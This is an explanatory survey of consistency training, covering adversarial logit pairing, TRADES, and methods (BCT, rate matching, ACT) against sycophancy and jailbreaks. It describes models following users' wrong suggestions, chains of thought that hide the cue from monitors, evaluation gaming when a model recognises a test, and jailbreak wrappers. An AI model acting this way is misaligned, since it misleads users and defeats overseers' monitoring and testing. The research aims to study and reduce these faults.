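The main result was on ImageNet, against an attacker who knew the network's weights, could change each colour value by up to 16 on a scale from 0 to 255, and aimed for a particular wrong class. Under these attacks, a network trained with ALP classified 27.9% of images correctly, compared with 3.9% for one with adversarial training and 1.5% for the best earlier defence. The longest attack in the evaluation took ten steps.

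The same experiments contained a warning sign. As a control, Kannan and colleagues trained a network to give similar logits to two randomly chosen images, usually of different classes. A picture of a 3 and a picture of an 8 shouldn't get the same scores, yet on house numbers this network kept 39.1% accuracy under attack, compared with 44.4% for adversarial training. On MNIST, penalising large logits, which they called logit squeezing, gave 86.4%. They took these results as evidence for a new defence that needed little computation.

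Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, tested the ImageNet model that Kannan and colleagues had released. They raised the number of PGD steps from 20, the evaluation code's default, to 100, which cut the model's accuracy significantly. With up to 1,000 steps, accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the attack produced the intended wrong class 98.6% of the time. When any wrong class counted as a success, accuracy was 0.1%. The allowed change to each image stayed the same, so the extra steps only made the search more thorough. In private correspondence, Kannan and colleagues accepted the result but said their published figures came from other models, which they had not released.

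The released model had also trained with the ordinary loss on clean images plus the pairing term, whereas Kannan and colleagues mainly recommended combining pairing with adversarial training. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, tested both versions on several datasets. They tried different step sizes and numbers of steps, and up to 10,000 random starting points per image:

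| Dataset | Training | Accuracy, default attack | Accuracy, strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 5.0% |
| | Pairing of random images | 62.4% | 4.1% |
| | Half adversarial training | 95.6% | 88.2% |
| | Half adversarial training with ALP | 97.2% | 89.9% |
| | Full adversarial training | 95.2% | 88.0% |
| | Full adversarial training with ALP | 96.6% | 85.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Released ALP model | 31.8% | 3.6% |
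| | Half adversarial training | 25.1% | 9.4% |
| | Half adversarial training with ALP | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| | Full adversarial training | 25.5% | 16.3% |
| | Full adversarial training with ALP | 25.4% | 16.5% |

"Half" means that half the training images were attacked. The two low-compute methods had almost no real robustness. ALP sometimes added a few points to half adversarial training, but it added nothing useful to full adversarial training, and on Tiny ImageNet it also lowered ordinary accuracy by 4.2 points. Mosbach and colleagues were not sure even the remaining gains were real.

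### How a consistency loss can hide errors

PGD searches for errors by taking steps that increase the loss, so it can miss an error if the loss doesn't keep rising along the way. Suppose an attacker can change an image along one dimension by any amount from 0 to 1, and the model gives a wrong answer for every change above 0.8. If the loss rises steadily from 0 to 0.8, small uphill steps will reach an error. But if the loss has a shallow dip at 0.3, a search that starts at 0 and moves in steps of 0.05 gets stuck just before the dip. The image is then counted as safe, even though every change above 0.8 still fools the model. A search that starts at 0.5, or takes steps large enough to cross the dip, will reach these errors.

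Both re-evaluations found surfaces of this kind. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the ALP model's loss around images and found it bumpier than an ordinary network's. Mosbach and colleagues found many local peaks. For some images, only a few of the 10,000 starting points led to an error.

The training objective does not rule this out. ALP's pairing term measures disagreement only at the point where a short search ended. It falls if the model becomes stable throughout the allowed range, but also if the loss surface changes so that short searches end somewhere harmless. *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods* (2019) points out that logit pairing also acts on the size of the logits, so the term can fall simply if the logits shrink. Suppose an image has logits (4, 0) and its attacked copy has (1, 3). The squared distance between them is 18. Halving all four numbers reduces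 it to 4.5, although the model still classifies the two images differently. The cross-entropy loss pushes against this shrinkage.

Accuracy under an attack is therefore only an upper limit on robustness, which may be much lower. Trying a second kind of attack does not necessarily bring the limit down. SPSA, an attack that estimates the gradient from the model's outputs, left the logit-squeezing network with 54.1% accuracy on MNIST, more than ten times its accuracy under the strongest PGD attack. Similarly, a language model that resists a fixed list of jailbreaks may still be vulnerable to others.

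### TRADES and the two parts of robust error

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, also trained on a consistency term, but derived it from the quantity they wanted to reduce. Robust error is the share of inputs for which at least one allowed change, including no change at all, leads to a wrong answer. It splits exactly into two parts:

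$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}}(f) = \mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}}(f) + \mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}(f)$$

$\mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}}$ is the ordinary error rate. $\mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}$ is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly but that lie so close to the decision boundary that an allowed change can push them across. Their method, TRADES, has one loss term for each part:

$$\min_f\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(f(X),Y\big) + \frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{X'\in\mathbb{B}(X,\epsilon)}\mathcal{L}\big(f(X),f(X')\big)\Big]$$

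Only the first term uses the label $Y$. The attack in the second term searches for the change that causes the most disagreement with the prediction on the original image, as in VAT, whereas ALP's attack uses the label. The search starts from a slightly noisy copy of the image because the gradient of the disagreement is zero at the original. Zhang and colleagues proved for two-class problems that a loss of this form is an upper bound on robust error, up to the lowest achievable ordinary error, a guarantee that ALP's squared distance lacked.

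Their CIFAR-10 results, with changes of up to about 8 on the 0 to 255 scale, can be divided in the same way:

| Training | Ordinary error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 12.70% | 40.26% | 52.96% |
| TRADES, $1/\lambda = 1$ | 11.36% | 39.50% | 50.86% |
| TRADES, $1/\lambda = 6$ | 15.08% | 28.31% | 43.39% |

Most of the robust error in each row comes from images the model classifies correctly when they are not attacked. A heavier consistency term cut this part of the error by about 11 points and raised ordinary error by nearly 4. In a separate series on a smaller network, raising $1/\lambda$ from 0.1 to 5 increased accuracy under attack from 26.5% to 50.6% and reduced ordinary accuracy from 91.3% to 81.7%.

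The result also held under a longer attack. With $1/\lambda$ at 6, accuracy was 56.61% against 20 steps and 56.43% against 1,000, whereas ALP's accuracy had fallen almost to zero. But adding steps is only one way to strengthen an attack, and *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) reports that evaluations can overestimate the robustness of TRADES models too.

### Robustness from unlabelled data

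Robustness seems to need much more data than ordinary accuracy. Under attack, one adversarially trained network correctly classified almost all its CIFAR-10 training images but only 46% of test images. The consistency term in TRADES doesn't use labels, so unlabelled images could supply the additional data.

Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019), in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, tested this by removing most of the labels from two datasets. The accuracies under a 20-step attack were:

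| Training data | CIFAR-10 (4,000 labels) | House numbers (1,000 labels) |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled images only | 32.5% | 66.0% |
| With the other images unlabelled | 54.1% | 84.4% |
| With labels for all images | 55.5% | 86.2% |

On CIFAR-10, the 32,000 unlabelled images gave about 94% of the improvement that the same images gave with labels. On house numbers, the share was about 91%.

They used two kinds of target. One was the network's current prediction with a stop-gradient, which makes the loss almost the same as VAT's, but with a multi-step search for the worst change. For the other, a fixed pseudo-label, they trained an ordinary classifier on the few labelled images, used it to label the rest, and then ran adversarial training on those labels. With many unlabelled images, fixed pseudo-labels worked better on CIFAR-10, while the two were about equal on house numbers. Using both together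 worked best.

The fixed targets work because a few thousand labels are enough to train a fairly accurate ordinary classifier, though not a robust one. The second model learns to keep giving the ordinary classifier's answers when the image is attacked. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) combines this idea with TRADES, using the ordinary classifier's prediction on the original image as the target for the attacked one. BCT is set up similarly, with the clean prompt in place of the original image.

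*Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) independently reported similar results. Adding 500,000 unlabelled images from a large web collection to CIFAR-10 beat the best earlier accuracy under several strong attacks by more than 5 points. On images of house numbers, unlabelled data improved robustness by 4 to 10 points, within a point of the gain from using the same images with labels. Uesato and colleagues also used the web collection and raised the best CIFAR-10 accuracy under the strongest attack then known from 52.58% to 56.30%. Unlabelled data can therefore help even when it does not come from a carefully sorted benchmark.

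### Excessive invariance

All these methods assume that a change below a certain size never alters the right answer. If the limit is too large, the training objective is wrong. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which inputs are numbers between 0 and 1 and the correct label switches every $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, inputs from 0 to 0.1 are negative, those from 0.1 to 0.2 are positive, and so on.

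| Classifier | Ordinary error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always correct | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Always "positive" | 50% | 0% | 50% |

Every number lies within 0.1 of one with the opposite label, so the perfect classifier changes its answer somewhere in the allowed range around every input. Robust error counts this as a mistake, even though the change is correct. The constant classifier has the lowest possible robust error, and TRADES approaches that classifier as the consistency term is weighted more heavily. This is the same collapse to a constant answer as in the cats-and-dogs example, but here it can happen even when every training label is correct, because the problem is the choice of perturbation.

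*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen et al., 2018) and *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr et al., 2020) studied this problem in real networks. Tramèr et al. altered images enough that people saw a different class, but kept the changes within the size that robust models had learned to ignore. The models kept their original answers, which were now wrong. Even a mathematical guarantee that a prediction will not change cannot prevent this error, because the prediction should change.

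A consistency term can make a network more stable within the range of perturbations it trained on without making it insensitive to larger ones. Miyato and colleagues found that the best $\epsilon$ for VAT on CIFAR-10 produced images that were almost unrecognisable, and that larger values made the results worse. When they distorted images beyond recognition, the VAT-trained network changed its answer more often than a network trained without VAT, which tended to keep the original label.

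In text, no single number marks the point at which edits change the meaning, so *Adversarial GLUE* used human annotators to check its examples. Automatic filters first removed unsuitable examples, including texts with more than 15% of their words altered. Five annotators then labelled each remaining example, which stayed in the benchmark only if at least four of them chose the original label.

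## Training a language model to ignore a user's suggested answer

If a user asks a multiple-choice question and mentions that they think the answer is A, many language models become more likely to choose A, so a user can mislead a model without an optimised attack. In 2024, Chua and colleagues introduced bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) to make models ignore such remarks. They were mainly interested in the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. A model that follows the user's suggestion usually writes an argument for A that looks like an independent assessment and doesn't mention the suggestion, so a reader can't tell why the model chose A.

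### How BCT works

The model first answers the clean prompt, including its reasoning. The researchers then add a cue to the prompt and fine-tune the model to write the same response as before, word for word. If $x_0$ is the clean prompt and $y$ is the response that the untrained model gave to it, the loss for a wrapped prompt $x$ is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCT}}(\theta) = -\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

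where $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ writes $y$ in reply to $x$. This is the cross-entropy with a pseudo-label, except that the pseudo-label is a whole written response.

One example is a question about property law. A developer has an option to buy some land for $100,000, the farmhouse on it burns down, and the developer wants $20,000 off the price. The model has to choose between four possible rulings.

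| | Clean prompt | Wrapped prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Text | The question and four options | "Through my experiences, I've found A usually holds", then the same question and options |
| GPT-3.5's answer | C, which is correct | A |
| Role in BCT | Supplies the target response | The model learns to give the target response here |

Given the wrapped prompt, GPT-3.5 retold the facts of the case in six steps and then picked A. It gave no legal reason for the choice and did not mention the user's remark.

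Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5-Turbo, a now long outdated OpenAI model, on about 10,000 such examples and an equal share of ordinary instructions. The cue was always some form of "I think the answer is A", with the letter picked at random. They used 64 paraphrases and placed the cue at different points in the prompt so that the model wouldn't learn to ignore only one particular sentence. They also trained a control model on its own responses to prompts without cues, because fine-tuning a model on its own output might be enough to change its behaviour.

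### The biased reasoning rate

A model that picks the suggested option has not necessarily followed the suggestion, because it might have picked that option anyway. The biased reasoning rate corrects for this:

$$\text{BRR} = P(\text{answer matches the cue}\mid\text{wrapped}) - P(\text{answer matches the cue}\mid\text{clean})$$

GPT-3.5 chose the suggested option on 35.5% of wrapped prompts and 12.5% of clean prompts, so its biased reasoning rate was 23 percentage points. After BCT, it chose the suggested option on 15.6% of wrapped prompts, which reduced the rate by 86%, to about 3 points. The test questions came from different datasets than the training questions, so the effect carried over to new tasks.

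Chua and colleagues also tested eight cues that the model had not seen in training. The table gives the biased reasoning rate in percentage points:

| Cue | What it does | GPT-3.5 | Control | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested answer (trained) | The user favours a wrong option | 23.0 | 16.5 | 3.1 |
| Are you sure? | The user doubts a correct answer | 49.5 | 38.6 | 17.0 |
| Wrong few-shot | An example in the prompt gives a wrong answer to the same question | 35.5 | 27.5 | 10.3 |
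| Squares | A black square marks the right option in the examples, but a wrong one in the question | 51.7 | 34.2 | 21.2 |
| Distractor fact | The prompt includes a trivial fact about a wrong option | 13.5 | 11.7 | 5.7 |
| Hindsight | Examples suggest judging a bet by its outcome instead of its odds | 34.4 | 33.4 | 25.0 |
| Post hoc | The model's previous turn contains a wrong answer inserted by the researchers | 33.2 | 31.5 | 24.5 |
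| Wrong argument | The prompt includes an argument for a wrong option | 66.8 | 72.0 | 59.2 |
| Position | Two answers to compare change places | 51.2 | 48.2 | 48.6 |
| Average of the eight untrained cues | | 42.5 | 37.4 | 26.6 |

(An appendix to the paper swaps the labels for "distractor fact" and "wrong argument", but its accuracy figures show which is which.)

The average rate over the untrained cues fell by 37%. About a third of that reduction also appeared in the control model, so that part came from fine-tuning on clean responses and not from the cues. The reduction varied widely by cue. The rate fell by about two thirds or more for "are you sure?" and the wrong example, but by only 11% for the wrong argument, and for position BCT did no better than the control. BCT couldn't have trained on position directly, because it needs a clean prompt, and any prompt that presents two answers has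 to put one of them first.

BCT also did not make the model's answers more consistent when questions were paraphrased. The researchers asked each of 600 questions in ten different wordings and measured how much the answers varied using entropy, which is 0 bits if all ten answers agree and about 1.16 bits if seven are A, two are B and one is C. GPT-3.5 averaged 1.01 bits, and both the BCT model and the control averaged 1.10. Training a model to ignore a user's opinion evidently did not teach it to ignore irrelevant wording in general.

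A small amount of BCT data produced most of the effect. With 2,000 cued examples in a training set of 100,000, the average rate on untrained cues was 66% of GPT-3.5's, compared with 62% (by the paper's rounding) in the main experiment. BCT also worked when the training responses contained answers without reasoning, though slightly less well, with a rate 70% of GPT-3.5's.

### Training without correct answers

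BCT needs no correct labels because it trains on the model's own answers. Chua and colleagues argue that this is most useful where people can't judge the reasoning themselves. They read 971 responses to difficult exam questions without knowing which model wrote each one, and looked for reasoning that was biased but coherent and supported the final answer. They found it in 27.2% of GPT-3.5's responses and 15.1% of the BCT model's. A grader who doesn't know the answer could easily approve such reasoning, and training on that approval would reward it. BCT avoids this problem by comparing two responses from the same model.

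The targets can be wrong, however. On the four datasets used for training, GPT-3.5's clean answers were between 59% and 91% correct. The average weighted by dataset size is about 78%, so more than a fifth of the targets were probably wrong. The targets stay fixed, so these mistakes can't lead to more wrong targets, but BCT has no confidence threshold to remove doubtful answers.

BCT can therefore at best restore the accuracy the model reaches without a cue. It nearly did so, raising accuracy on prompts with a wrong suggestion from 48.0% to 59.0%, compared with the trained model's 59.4% on clean prompts.

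BCT can also make a model ignore good advice. If the model answers B without a suggestion and the user correctly suggests C, BCT trains the model to keep answering B. The tests used only wrong suggestions, so they could not measure how often this happens. BCT also lowered accuracy from 52.4% to 45.0% on tasks where the model has to follow an instruction that looks like a mistake, such as repeating a sentence exactly, including its errors. In the control, accuracy fell only to 49.5%. Chua and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to ignore some instructions along with the misleading remarks. It did as well as before on a general test of following instructions.

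### Losing mention of the cue

The target response comes from a prompt without a cue, so it never mentions one. Suppose the user suggests A and the model replies, "You suggested A, but the law supports C." The answer is right and the suggestion did not affect it, but the loss still penalises the first three words because they are not in the target. The model can therefore lower its loss both by resisting the cue and by not mentioning it, and it may learn one without the other.

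*Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (Imran, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a bad outcome called obfuscation, in which the user's suggestion still changes the model's answer but the model no longer mentions it. Developers read chains of thought, or have other models read them, to catch bad behaviour. If a model writes that it chose A because the user wanted A, a monitor can flag the response. If bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) removes only that statement, the model remains just as sycophantic, and its sycophancy is harder to detect.

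The original experiments could hardly have detected this. Chua and colleagues checked 1,040 biased responses by hand and found that the models almost never mentioned the cue, even before BCT. When the cue was a suggested answer, GPT-3.5 mentioned it in 4% of 84 biased responses, and the BCT model in none of 42. At a rate of 4%, fewer than two mentions would be expected in 42 responses, so finding none is weak evidence of a change. The rate could fall further in newer models that mention cues more often.

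### Rate matching

The alternative that Imran and colleagues propose is rate matching, which compares how often a model does something on each prompt and leaves the wording of its responses free. For every question, the model writes 128 responses to the clean prompt and 128 to the wrapped one. A classifier $T$ gives each response a 1 if it chooses the option that the cue favours and a 0 otherwise. The average of these scores is the rate $p_x$ for the wrapped prompt and $p_{\text{ref}}$ for the clean prompt. Response $y_i$ to the wrapped prompt then earns the reward

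$$r_i = -(p_x - p_{\text{ref}})\,\big(T(x,y_i) - p_x\big)$$

Reinforcement learning makes responses with higher rewards more likely. A separate penalty keeps the model from moving too far from its original behaviour.

Suppose the model chooses the favoured option in 40% of its responses to the wrapped prompt and 5% of its responses to the clean one. The gap is 0.35, and the rewards are

$$\text{favoured option: } -0.35\times(1-0.40) = -0.21 \qquad \text{any other option: } -0.35\times(0-0.40) = +0.14$$

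Training therefore makes the favoured option less likely. Once the rate on the wrapped prompt has fallen to 10%, the rewards are −0.045 for choosing that option and +0.005 otherwise, and at 5% both are zero. If the rate dropped to 2%, the signs would reverse, giving a small positive reward for choosing the favoured option. So rate matching trains the model to choose the user's option as often as it would have without the suggestion, not to contradict the user.

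A response that chooses the favoured option gets −0.21 whether or not it mentions the cue. This doesn't fully protect honest reasoning, because responses that mention the cue may be more likely to follow it. If 40 of 100 responses choose the favoured option, and 30 of those 40 mention the cue while only 15 of the other 60 do, the average reward is about −0.09 for responses that mention the cue and +0.08 for those that don't, so training discourages mentioning it. Imran and colleagues acknowledge this risk and warn that rewarding only the final answer can still change the reasoning indirectly.

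Rate matching also works without a clean prompt. With two orderings of the same answers, for example, training could move both rates towards their average, which would suit the position bias that BCT could not address. The reference rate comes from the current model rather than a stored response, so it can drift during training. An optional second reward keeps this rate close to its starting value. The experiments did not use this reward, because each cue pointed to a randomly chosen wrong option that nothing in the clean prompt distinguished from the other wrong options.

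### Comparing the two methods

Imran and colleagues tested both methods on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, and GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. They trained the models on a single cue, in which the user presents an argument for a wrong option as someone else's. In the 2024 experiments, training on suggested answers had barely improved the model's behaviour on this cue. They then tested the models on that cue and five others with very difficult questions from the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam.

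They measured a switch rate, the share of questions on which the model chose the favoured option with the cue but not without it. They also measured a mention rate, the share of those switched responses that contained any text that would make no sense without the cue. The results compared with the untrained models were:

| Measure | Model | BCT | Rate matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch rate, trained cue | Llama 3.1 8B | Fell, by more than with rate matching | Fell |
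| | GPT-OSS-20B | Fell, by more than with rate matching | Fell |
| Switch rate, average of five untrained cues | Llama 3.1 8B | Fell | Fell about equally |
| | GPT-OSS-20B | No significant change | Fell |
| Mention rate, trained cue | Llama 3.1 8B | Fell substantially | No significant fall |
| | GPT-OSS-20B | Fell substantially | Fell significantly |
| Mention rate, average of five untrained cues | Llama 3.1 8B | Fell substantially | No significant fall |
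| | GPT-OSS-20B | Fell substantially | Rose significantly |

BCT failed to reduce the average switch rate on GPT-OSS-20B mainly because it made the post hoc cue, the only test cue spread over several turns of conversation, more effective. In 2024, BCT reduced GPT-3.5's bias on the same type of cue, so its effect on untrained cues seems to depend on the model and on the cue used for training.

The mention rate could in principle have fallen without the model learning to hide anything. The rate covers only questions on which the model switched, and BCT changes which questions those are. If BCT mostly fixed the cases in which the model openly followed the argument, the model would mention it in a smaller share of the remaining cases. The GPT-OSS-20B results make this explanation less likely. On the untrained cues, BCT left the average switch rate roughly unchanged, but the mention rate still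 fell. Control models, trained to agree across two copies of the same clean prompt, kept mentioning the cue about as often as before, so fine-tuning alone did not cause the fall.

Rate matching used roughly four times as much compute as BCT. Its 64 training questions required 16,384 sampled responses, while BCT used 4,096 training examples, half of them ordinary instructions. But BCT needed at least 2,000 questions to reduce the switch rate significantly, so rate matching may be the better choice when suitable questions are scarce.

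Imran and colleagues point out weaknesses in both measures. The switch rate uses one response per prompt, so it includes chance changes. A model that picks a given option 20% of the time, regardless of the cue, would have a switch rate of $0.8\times0.2$, or 16%, but a biased reasoning rate of zero. Chance matters here because the questions were so hard that the untrained models answered only 11 to 13% correctly. The mention rate includes even vague references to the cue, which a monitor that doesn't know what to look for could miss. The study also covers only two fairly small models and multiple-choice questions. BCT's reductions were smaller than in 2024, perhaps because the training questions were much easier than the test questions, but the researchers did not test this explanation.

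### Equal behaviour in tests and in deployment

Language models can often recognise a test, and a model that behaves better when it recognises one will look safer than it is. Imran and colleagues call this problem evaluation gaming and want to apply rate matching to it. The cue here is anything that makes a prompt look like a test.

BCT seems a poor fit for training a model to behave the same way when it notices signs of a test. Jannes Elstner, a co-author of the rate matching paper, points out that a user's guess is irrelevant to how a model should reason, whereas a sign that a prompt is a test is true information about the model's situation. BCT would train the model to notice the sign and then write its reasoning as if it had not. This might teach a model to keep such knowledge out of its chain of thought more generally. He suggests basing the reward only on the final action, so that the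 model can discuss the test freely as long as it behaves the same way.

The proposal is to use deployment-like prompts as the reference and pull behaviour on test-like prompts towards them. Suppose a model misbehaves on 20% of deployment-like prompts but only 2% of test-like ones. A response that misbehaves in a test then earns a reward of

$$-(0.02-0.20)\times(1-0.02) \approx +0.18$$

so training makes the model behave worse in tests. This is deliberate, because the tests then reveal how the model behaves in use, and ordinary safety training can work on the true rate. Nobody has yet reported an experiment that applies rate matching in this way.

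A model could satisfy the objective by treating every training prompt as a test. Elstner raised this objection to a similar idea, arguing that once the model always assumes it is being tested, it behaves the same on both kinds of prompt and the training signal disappears. The model might still behave differently on real tasks that look nothing like the training prompts.

The rate matching paper raises a related concern. Consistency training opposes whatever earlier training led the model to behave better in tests, but doesn't remove its effects. The model might satisfy both by becoming consistent on the kinds of prompts that developers train on and check, while keeping the fault elsewhere. Developers would then trust it more than they should. Consistency training can also amplify a fault the model already has, including sycophancy. For these reasons, the paper advises against making consistency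 training part of standard safety training yet. It suggests that developers keep a consistency-trained copy alongside the model they release and compare the two on the same tests. A large difference would be a reason to suspect evaluation gaming, though it could also be a side effect of the extra training.

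## Matching outputs or activations against sycophancy and jailbreaks

BCT trains a model to reproduce a response word for word. In October 2025, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested an alternative, activation consistency training (ACT), which trains only the model's internal state while it reads the prompt. They compared the two methods on five models, testing each against sycophancy and jailbreaks.

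### Activation patching

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, and every layer reads this list and adds to its values. This running total is called the residual stream, and its values after a given layer are that layer's activations. A token's activations can depend on every earlier token, so a user's opinion at the start of a prompt can affect the activations at the end, where the model begins its response.

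Before training anything, Irpan and colleagues tested whether the right activations would be enough to stop sycophancy. They used activation patching, a technique that Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe in detail:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the wrapped prompt, but overwrite some of the activations with the saved ones.
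3. Check whether the model now behaves as it did on the clean prompt.

If patching restores the clean behaviour, the patched activations are sufficient for it. Testing whether they are also necessary requires patching in the opposite direction.

The test gave Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight Google model, multiple-choice questions with a wrong suggestion. Patching in clean activations at every layer and prompt position raised the rate at which the model avoided sycophancy from 49% to 86%. Patching only layer 20 raised it to 65%.

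Overwriting every layer and position removes almost everything the model has computed from the wrapped prompt, so it is close to running the clean prompt. The 86% is best read as a ceiling for what ACT could achieve on this model. The layer 20 result is more informative because it suggests that the cue influences the answer through several layers. In a blog post about the paper, Irpan, Turner and colleagues describe patching only the tokens shared at the end of both prompts. If the 86% came from that narrower patch, it would be stronger evidence.

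### The ACT loss

Patching needs a clean version of every prompt, which nobody has when a real user writes one. ACT instead trains the network to produce the clean activations by itself. For a wrapped prompt $p_w$ and its clean version $p_c$, the loss is

$$\ell_{\text{ACT}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{t,l}\Big[\big\|h_{\theta,t,l}(p_w) - \text{sg}\big(h_{\theta_{\text{init}},t,l}(p_c)\big)\big\|^2\Big]$$

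where $h_{\theta,t,l}(p)$ is the list of activations at token $t$ and layer $l$, $\theta$ stands for the current weights and $\theta_{\text{init}}$ for the weights before training. The symbol sg marks the stop-gradient, and the loss is an average over all layers and all matching tokens.

ACT's target comes from a frozen copy of the original model, whereas UDA's target changed during training. Because ACT's target is fixed, it protects against collapse to a constant, as BCT's stored responses do.

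When Irpan and colleagues matched activations at every token position, the model's behaviour diverged. They therefore matched only the longest ending that the two prompts share, which made training more stable. If a user writes "I like answer A, but what do you think?" before a question, the shared ending includes the whole question. If a jailbreak adds text after the request, the shared ending is only the fixed formatting at the end of every prompt. They note that in practice it is usually just this formatting. ACT matches activations at fewer positions on such jailbreaks, though it still reduced their success.

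Even an ACT loss of zero would not guarantee the same response with and without the wrapper, because the model can still attend to the wrapper's tokens while generating, and ACT does not constrain those tokens' activations.

The ACT loss had a weight of only $10^{-4}$, because even small gradients from it could change the model's behaviour a lot. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), which uses the same weight, explains that activations can reach magnitudes of 100 to 300 or more. A difference of 20 in a single value adds 400 to the squared distance, which the weight reduces to 0.04.

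### Data and baselines

The experiments covered Gemma 2 (2B and 27B), Gemma 3 (4B and 27B) and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a frontier model at the time, with its thinking mode off. For sycophancy, the training questions came from the same sources as in Chua and colleagues' work, and the prompts included a user who prefers a wrong answer. The test questions came from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and accuracy on the unmodified exam served as a check on capability.

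The jailbreak data took more preparation:

1. Take harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection, as the clean prompts.
2. Wrap each one in several ways, for example in a role-play or a long list of harmless requests.
3. Collect the model's responses to the clean and wrapped prompts.
4. Keep a pair only if the model refused the clean prompt and answered the wrapped one.

The filter dropped requests that the model answered even in their clean form, since those responses would be bad targets, and pairs that the model refused in both forms. This left between 830 and 1,330 pairs, depending on how readily the model refused. For sycophancy, the target was the model's answer to each clean question, whether or not it was correct.

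The two baselines also trained on written responses. Direct preference optimization (DPO) makes one response to a prompt more likely relative to another response to the same prompt. The preferred response was the model's response to the clean prompt, and the rejected one was its response to the wrapped prompt. DPO is therefore close to BCT, but it also pushes the model away from its current bad response. The other baseline was ordinary fine-tuning on responses from older models.

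For each method, Irpan and colleagues tried several learning rates and kept the run with the highest harmonic mean of $s$ and $h$, $2sh/(s+h)$, on validation data. For jailbreaks, $s$ is the share of attacks that fail and $h$ is the share of harmless requests that the model answers.

### Sycophancy results

The table shows how often each model avoided sycophancy when the user suggested a wrong answer:

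| Model | Untrained | BCT | ACT | DPO | Older responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% | 72.0% | 61.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% | 71.9% | 70.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% | 66.1% | 64.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% | 72.5% | 73.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% | 73.0% | 81.4% |

Irpan and colleagues conclude that BCT and ACT reduce sycophancy equally well. The Gemma results broadly support this, but on Gemini 2.5 Flash, ACT's gain was within the margin of error. Flash's MMLU accuracy fell from 90.3% to 87.8% with ACT and to 89.1% with BCT. DPO was the best method on the smallest model but made Flash considerably more sycophantic.

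ACT raised Gemma 3 27B's MMLU accuracy from 81.4% to 83.3%, although it never trains on an answer. Irpan and colleagues suggest that learning to ignore irrelevant facts may help the model focus on relevant ones, or that ACT may just prepare it for multiple-choice questions.

When ACT updated only the second half of the layers in Gemma 2 2B, the model avoided sycophancy 60.0% of the time, compared with 64.0% when ACT updated every layer. This fits the patching result, in which one layer was not enough.

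### Jailbreak results

Two test sets measured attack success: ClearHarm, which contains plainly harmful requests, and jailbreak attempts from WildguardTest. Two others, XSTest and part of WildJailbreak, contain harmless requests that look harmful. The results for Gemini 2.5 Flash were:

| Training | Attack success, ClearHarm | Attack success, WildguardTest | Harmless requests answered, XSTest | Harmless requests answered, WildJailbreak |
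|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| BCT | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |
| ACT | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% | 95.2% |
| DPO | 3.5% | 8.1% | 83.7% | 63.8% |
| Older responses | 11.2% | 13.9% | 82.6% | 87.5% |

After BCT, attacks succeeded 5.7% of the time and the model answered 75.5% of harmless requests. After ACT, attacks succeeded 38.1% of the time and the model answered 88.3%. Each figure is an average over two test sets.

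ACT did much better on the older Gemma 2 27B. It cut attack success on ClearHarm from 71.3% to 13.5%, and the model answered slightly more harmless requests than before. On Gemma 3 27B, it only reduced attack success from 76.4% to 56.3%. Irpan and colleagues speculate that ACT teaches a model to detect unsafe prompts with few false alarms but many misses.

After BCT, Flash tended to refuse jailbreaks directly, while after ACT it gave longer explanations and more often stayed in the role the jailbreak assigned while withholding the dangerous information. BCT trains the model on particular words, which may make its responses less varied.

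A prompted copy of Gemini 2.5 Flash judged all the responses. The researchers checked it on a sample chosen to include difficult cases, and agreed with 91% of its judgements about unsafe answers but only 79% of those about refusals of harmless requests. The figures for harmless requests are also less certain because they come from few prompts, 86 from XSTest and 105 from WildJailbreak.

### How each loss affected the other

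Irpan and colleagues tracked the losses of both BCT and ACT while training Gemma 3 4B against sycophancy. Neither method substantially reduced the other's loss, which suggests that they teach the model different things. BCT increased the distance between the clean and wrapped activations, which ACT minimizes, and ACT barely changed BCT's cross-entropy loss. Gautam, Shah and colleagues later found that BCT again mainly reduced its own loss, while methods that train different internal parts of the network reduced one another's.

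A model can give the clean response even when its activations are quite different, and closer activations do not necessarily make the exact target response more likely. For example, a model that refuses in different words from the target response resists the jailbreak but still has a high BCT loss.

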